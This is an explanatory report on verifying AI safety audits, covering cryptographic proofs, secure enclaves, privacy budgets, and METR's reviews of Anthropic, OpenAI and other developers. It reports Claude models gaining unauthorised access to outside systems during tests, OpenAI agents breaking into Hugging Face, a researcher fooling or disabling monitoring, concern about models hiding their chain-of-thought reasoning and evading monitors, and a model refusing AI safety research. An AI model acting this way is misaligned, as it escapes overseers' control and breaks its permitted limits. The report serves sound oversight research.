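A party can sometimes prove a fact without revealing the evidence for it. Suppose someone draws a card face down from an ordinary deck. She can prove that it is red, without revealing which red card it is, by laying out all 26 black cards from the rest of the deck. A zero-knowledge proof does the same for statements about computations. It convinces a checker that a statement is true, with a negligible chance of error, and reveals nothing else.

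*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes such a system for language models. The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and in practice no other weights would match it. The auditor then sends a prompt, and the developer returns the model's answer with a separate proof for each layer. Each proof shows that the layer's output was calculated correctly from the committed weights and the previous layer's output. A false answer has about a 3 in 10³⁷ chance of passing all the checks.

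The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Wang ran full proofs only for layers much narrower than those of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. For a model of that size, he projects that proving one pass would take about 14 minutes of graphics-processor time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. A model normally needs one pass for every token (word or piece of a word) it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter version would take about 18 days.

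Methods that need less computation give up some certainty or some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes one in which the developer commits to a record of every intermediate value, then reveals only a sample of them. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the checker sees the weights along the sampled path.

An auditor can also save work by verifying only some layers. In Wang's system, an auditor that checks a random half of the layers catches tampering with a single layer half the time, and four independent audits catch it about 94 per cent of the time. The developer must commit to its calculation before it learns which layers the auditor will check. Otherwise, it can tamper with the layers that won't be checked.

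These proofs certify that a particular model gave a particular answer. *FairZK* (2025) proves a property of the model itself, a fairness score calculated from its weights. The checker learns the score and the model's architecture but not the weights. This is possible because the score has a formula. Nobody has such a formula for whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so a proof about this danger can only certify the results of tests.

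Developers would withhold less if they could prove their results at low cost without revealing the details. In the earlier model of costly disclosure, if such a proof cut the loss from publishing from 0.1 to 0.02, the threshold for withholding would fall from 0.2 to 0.04. A developer could no longer credibly claim that its evidence would expose trade secrets. That claim is still credible for large models because these proofs are currently too expensive to produce.

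### Testing inside secure hardware

NanoZK hides the weights from the auditor but doesn't hide the prompts from the developer, because the developer has to run them. Secure hardware can protect both the weights and the prompts. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which outsiders can check against the chip manufacturer's certificates.

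In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was GPT-2 and the test had five rows of data.

Trask and colleagues then applied the method to a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with private safety prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. The developer and the evaluator first check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends its weights and the evaluator sends its prompts, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, sends summary scores to the evaluator and shuts down. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say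 that one side previously had to hand over either its questions or its weights.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code, but the hidden code could leak the other side's secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out lines of its code only if every function those lines call is on an approved list. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave.

The test results are only as trustworthy as the hardware. Trask and colleagues say that if the enclave's software has no weaknesses, the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. In their pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators' protection against Google depended largely on the chip manufacturers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that enclave designers have tended to accept weaker resistance to physical attacks for more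 speed. This is a serious gap if the developer also houses the machines.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same audit on several manufacturers' chips, so that users can rely on whichever they trust. But each extra chip holds another copy of the secrets, which can leak if any one chip is compromised.

Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors. The enclave roughly doubled the price, but most of the extra cost came from not using graphics processors. Newer hardware has removed much of this disadvantage.

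| Method | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (Wang) | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | About 14 minutes per pass, projected |
| Zero-knowledge proof (*Towards Verifiable AI*) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds to prove, 2.4 to check |
| Enclave on ordinary processors (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor |
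| Enclave with a graphics processor (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% extra computing, a figure cited from 2023 |
| Enclave with a graphics processor (*Crypto x AI*) | Llama, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Under 7% extra for the smaller model, almost nothing for the larger |

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still describes running large models entirely inside enclaves as impractical, because memory is limited and the models run more slowly. The figures for graphics processors suggest that speed is no longer the main problem. On memory, Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves could not span several graphics processors, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between processors.

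### What a certificate leaves open

An attestation of the test software doesn't show that customers use the same model that was tested. The evaluator can't see the weights, so a developer could submit a safer version and deploy another. Schnabl and colleagues prevent this by having customers use the model inside an enclave too. That enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the published audit and doesn't run the model if they differ. The developer then has to serve every customer from secure hardware, and it needs a new audit whenever it changes the weights. If it serves a full-size model after an audit of a compressed one, customers also have to accept that the two behave alike. In Schnabl and colleagues' trial, the compressed model got 51 per cent of questions right on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59 per cent for the full-size one.

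A certificate can't make a test more accurate either. The earlier test passes every safe model and one dangerous model in five. Suppose the decision-maker starts with a belief of 0.5 that the deployed model is dangerous, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the developer submitted a safe stand-in. A pass then lowers that belief only to 0.29. If hardware proves that the deployed model was the one tested, a pass lowers it to 0.17. No certificate can lower it further, because the remaining doubt comes from the dangerous models that the test misses.

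The disclosure game assumes that everyone knows how each test works. Hiding the questions breaks that assumption, and a score means little to a decision-maker that doesn't know what the auditor asked. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the auditor and the regulator agree on the questions beforehand and keep them from the developer. The regulator can then interpret the score, but customers and the developer have to take the auditor's and the regulator's word that the test was fair.

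### Privacy budgets

An auditor may also have to protect people whose records appear in its data, for instance when it checks whether a hiring or lending model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise to each published statistic. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much one person's record can influence what the auditor publishes. In the basic version, changing one record can multiply the probability of any published result by at most $e^\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy. The auditor has a total privacy budget, and every release uses part of it.

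The auditor therefore does best to use the whole of a fixed budget on one release. If the auditor instead divides it equally among $k$ releases of the same statistic, each gets $\varepsilon/k$ and, with a standard type of noise, is $k$ times as noisy as a single release would be. Averaging them reduces the noise only by a factor of $\sqrt k$, so four releases leave twice as much noise as one. An unlimited number of runs with unrelated errors would normally bring beliefs close to certainty, but here disclosure ends when the budget runs out.

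Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study an auditor that announces how it will divide its budget and its capacity for follow-up investigations among several kinds of harm. The developer then decides where to focus its effort on reducing harm. It cares about what the audit will expose and about its own costs, so it works hardest on the harms that the auditor can observe best.

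They measure the result by an observability gap, which counts harm more heavily the more it matters and the less the auditor can see of it:

$$B=\sum_j w_j\,(1-\pi_j\alpha_j)\,g_j$$

For each kind of harm $j$, $w_j$ is its importance to society, $\pi_j$ is its share of follow-up capacity, $\alpha_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how informative the noisy statistic is, and $g_j$ is the harm that remains after the developer's efforts. The worked example has three equally large harms. The first matters three times as much as each of the others, and the total privacy budget is 3.

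| | Equal division | Division that favours the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Follow-up capacity | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Developer's effort | 0.177 on each | 0.375, 0.049, 0.049 |
| Remaining harm | 0.838 of each | 0.687, 0.952, 0.952 |
| Remaining harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The gap shrinks by 17 per cent, but the weighted harm falls by only 5 per cent, and the unweighted total rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from better observation of the most important harm. If the developer had left its efforts unchanged, the gap would have been almost exactly the same, at 2.73. A regulator that used the gap as its target could therefore report progress while people suffered nearly as much harm as before.

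The developer's reaction can also widen the gap. Burnat and Davidson prove this for two otherwise identical harms when the developer uses its whole budget for reducing harm. If the auditor observes one harm better than the other, the developer neglects the less well observed one, and the gap is larger than if it had divided its effort equally. The proof requires that the neglected harm count at least as much toward the gap as the other, after accounting for both its importance and how poorly the auditor observes it.

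They also show that auditing hardest where the initial harm is greatest isn't always best. In their counterexample, two harms are equally large and important, but the statistic for one stays clearer under the same amount of privacy protection. The auditor can reduce the gap by moving some of the privacy budget to the less clear statistic, where it adds more information.

Burnat and Davidson propose a method that searches for a better division by predicting the developer's response. In simulations where all harms mattered equally, it reduced the gap by 5–14 per cent compared with equal division. When some harms mattered more than others, it reduced the gap by 20–44 per cent compared with equal division and by 13–20 per cent compared with division in proportion to importance. At the tightest privacy budget, all the methods did about equally well.

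All of this evidence is synthetic. The observability score is not a probability of detection, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm goes undetected. The model also assumes that a regulator or a trusted service adds the noise. A developer that controlled the noise could make the statistics useless. Burnat and Davidson don't claim that anyone yet audits AI models for harm in this way, and they leave open whether real developers would shift their efforts as the model predicts.

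## How do real exchanges between developers and auditors end?

In the documented cases, an exchange usually ends when a report is ready to publish, often while the auditor still has objections. The interests of developers and auditors are rarely strictly opposed. An auditor paid by the developer wants more work, and an unpaid auditor needs access to the next model. The developer and the auditor both gain when outsiders trust the audit.

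The best-documented exchanges involve METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens for its evaluations. Donors fund much of its work, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for supporters, presents its "unprecedented access" to companies' models as an achievement. If a company cut off that access, METR would lose both the chance to review its models and an achievement to show supporters.

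Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position probably gains from a credible outside review, even one with some criticism.

### When both gain by staying silent

Shared interests can stop disclosure, as shown by an example from Koessler and colleagues that was mentioned earlier when discussing deadlines. Each party controls the evidence about one property and can reveal all of it or none. In an audit, the auditor might have evidence of a weakness in the model, and the developer might have evidence of a weakness in the auditor's methods. The table lists the developer's payoff first.

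| | Auditor stays silent | Auditor discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer discloses | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With a fixed number of rounds, both parties disclose and each gets 1.

Without a deadline, the threat of retaliation can keep both parties silent. The threat is credible because, if one party discloses, the other gets a payoff of 1 by disclosing too and 0 by staying silent. The party that disclosed first then gets 1 instead of 3. In the game that Koessler and colleagues describe, mutual silence is one equilibrium, and both parties disclosing at once is another.

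The reply doesn't have to be certain. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $d$ that a regulator cuts the exchange off. A party that breaks the silence gets 4 if the cut-off comes before the reply and 1 otherwise, so it expects

$$4d+(1-d)=1+3d$$

This is more than 3 only if $d$ is above 2/3. Even if the regulator has a 50% chance of losing patience after the first round, both parties do better to stay silent.

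The same calculation applies to a series of audits by the same auditor. Suppose the auditor and the developer each get 3 per audit as long as both hold back. An auditor that publishes something damaging gets 4 once, and then 1 in every later audit because the developer retaliates. The auditor does at least as well by holding back if, after each audit, there is at least a one in three chance of another.

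METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a mild version of this restraint. METR writes that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, which affected how it designed the process and which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It has also published conclusions that companies would not have chosen, so these relationships clearly don't amount to mutual silence.

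### What happens when the auditor no longer depends on the firm

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions.

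About half of the plants kept that system. The others got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. Under the new one, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, on average by about a fifth of the typical variation between plants (0.21 standard deviations).

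The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The auditors also measured and reported instead of trading disclosures with the plants. Back-checks only work when a second team can repeat the measurement, and many judgements about AI models are harder to repeat than a chimney reading.

As in the reformed system, the company doesn't pay for METR's reviews. But the company still decides whether to let METR in, and outsiders can't back-check a conclusion that depends on confidential evidence.

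### The 2025 pilot

METR's reviews record requests and replies in unusual detail. But there are few such reviews, the companies took part voluntarily, and nearly everything known about the reviews comes from METR or the companies. Nobody has compared single-round reviews with similar multi-round ones, so METR's reviews can't show how much information the extra rounds themselves add.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. On 20 August 2025, it gave a small METR team a draft of this argument, including the passages it planned to redact, and a draft of its internal review.

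METR then sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. That assumption covers evidence METR didn't know to ask about. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would make a false answer riskier. Anthropic completed the checklist, but its answers remain private.

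METR followed up with five requests.

| What METR asked about | How Anthropic replied |
|---|---|
| How it had checked the accuracy of its monitoring | It shared evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona seen in early versions of the model | It shared evidence |
| How much more computing went into newer models | It shared a little at first and more later, but METR could not verify the estimates |
| Whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning | It first called the pressure negligible, then found that it may not have been |
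| Whether any employee had blown the whistle | It had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage |

The fourth request is the clearest example of what a second question can achieve. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If training penalises bad reasoning, the model may learn to hide it instead of abandoning it. Anthropic's first answer would have stood if METR had not asked for details. Anthropic then investigated, found evidence against its answer, revised parts of its report and later published information on the subject. It apparently didn't know the truth when it first replied, so this part of the exchange resembled the basic game.

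Other questions were still open when METR published its review on 28 October, two days after Anthropic sent the last version of its report. METR had asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but it managed to interview only one. It found no substantial inconsistencies. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

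METR agreed that the risk was low, and none of the remaining issues changed that conclusion, which may be why it didn't insist on more disclosure. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR also said publicly that it found Anthropic's redactions reasonable. Like the certificates described earlier, that statement gave outsiders some assurance that the redacted passages didn't contain bad news.

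### Two versions of one review

The next exchange, over Claude Opus 4.6, took a month in early 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 February | Anthropic shares a draft of its risk report |
| After 11 February | METR asks for more information on over two dozen points |
| 25 February | METR shares its draft review |
| 3 March | Anthropic shares a revised report |
| 4 March | METR submits an original and an updated review for Anthropic to check |
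| 12 March | METR publishes both |

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists in an appendix. METR still recommends reading the review of the February draft, which covers the report as METR first received it. With both versions, readers can see which improvements Anthropic made only after an outside group objected.

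Anthropic answered some of METR's questions privately and did not add the answers to its report. For instance, METR asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained, but the public doesn't know what the explanation was.

METR did make other private answers public. Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability but made it slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments. A disclosure can therefore help a developer on one property and hurt it on another. The two-claim example leaves out this possibility because its claims are unrelated.

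METR also found a problem by comparing two public documents. The risk report said that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The system card, in which Anthropic describes the model's testing, showed that five had originally given more positive answers but changed them after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured the employees.

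Anthropic redacted five passages of its report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing the redacted text would have added little to public understanding, although it believed Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review, but METR only reworded one minor objection to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, which weakened the veto. If no review had appeared, outsiders would have noticed and could have suspected that Anthropic had blocked it.

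METR again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. Some of its confidence came from outside the exchange. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of another report by Anthropic, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied on a staff survey that had too few participants and questions that were not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

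METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only that evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence gathered since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator who was told only that METR and Anthropic agreed would have learned the right conclusion, but not that Anthropic had failed to establish it.

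METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on new material from Anthropic, Anthropic's earlier answers to more than two dozen questions, and the redacted passages METR had already read. An auditor keeps what it learned in one exchange, so its second review of the same company starts with more information than its first. METR again published an original and an updated review, and promised another if Anthropic's final text changed anything important.

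### Four companies at once

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which parts of their private information METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report.

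METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it hard to shut down. Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking its monitoring systems. According to METR's *Progress Report*, the researcher fooled or disabled the systems with modest effort, but the systems would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also monitored the researcher's notes.

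The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response, so it effectively had the last turn in this round. But it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026 and wanted the companies to take part again, which may help explain why it chose to leave out some unflattering claims.

The companies could redact their own private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also withdraw at any time before they approved the use of their information, and METR wouldn't disclose it. The four named companies stayed to the end, but outsiders can't tell whether another withdrew, because it would look the same as a company that never took part. As in Dye's model of silence, this lets a company with something to hide go undetected.

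### More access, more redaction

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led to further reviews, and the reviewers had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

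METR had much wider access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with its researchers. The investigation lasted 11 weeks, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before.

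METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. For example, METR publicly reported that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement, as thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

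METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They can't check METR's interpretation, which matters because much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

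Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a legitimate reason, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers.

| METR review | Company's control over publication | What the company removed or changed |
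|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Review before publication | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redaction and veto | The wording of one minor objection |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction and silent withdrawal | Some supporting details |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

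The largest redactions came with some of the widest access. When an auditor sees more of a company's secrets, more of its evidence is confidential, so wider access can replace a limit on what the auditor sees with a limit on what it can publish. But five cases are too few to establish a pattern. The subject of the November study may also explain its redactions, since information about faster AI research is unusually valuable to competitors.

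Anthropic didn't use its control to prevent disagreement. METR published a companion review on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. McCandlish responded that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy, so the public exchange was due to continue after the private one had ended.

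### Investigations after something goes wrong

An auditor's request can bring out evidence before the auditor has seen anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts.

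In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After a more thorough analysis, it concluded that the models were biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they acted recklessly.

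METR's agreement with Anthropic for an independent investigation has an initial term of eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both sides have to agree to any extension. Either can therefore end the exchange when the eight weeks end, even if the other has more questions.

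As of 23 November 2026, METR's *Updates* listed no report on these incidents. But the list is incomplete, since it omits METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic.

METR had already published an investigation of OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They examined events from 26 June to 13 July 2026.

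The investigation didn't cover earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response. OpenAI could redact private information, but METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. That assurance covers only questions within the investigation's scope, and a narrow scope can leave other questions unresolved even if no one refuses to answer them.

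### What the new pledges change

Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, as part of its call for the industry to slow the pace of AI development. METR's autumn reviews don't show how this will work. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic announced its new terms for independent evaluators. They didn't have the access Anthropic described, and they expect different terms in future. McCandlish said that the study of AI research also began well before the pledge and was separate from it.

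An embedded evaluator could find evidence that an outside auditor wouldn't know to request. METR's short placements inside companies suggest what this might add. After the three weeks at Anthropic, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR reported finding new vulnerabilities at both companies.

An evaluator embedded in the company could see nearly everything and still not control what it publishes. It might have to leave most of its evidence out of its report, as METR did in November. Its independence also depends on whether the company can replace it or end its access after an unwelcome finding.

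A pledge leaves these decisions with the developer, and ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. A law could instead require an audit, forbid silent withdrawal and specify what the auditor must be free to publish. It could also have a public body assign auditors and pay them from a central fund. A law that only required an audit, and let each developer choose and pay its own auditor, would recreate the system under which Gujarat's auditors missed most of the plants that broke the limit.
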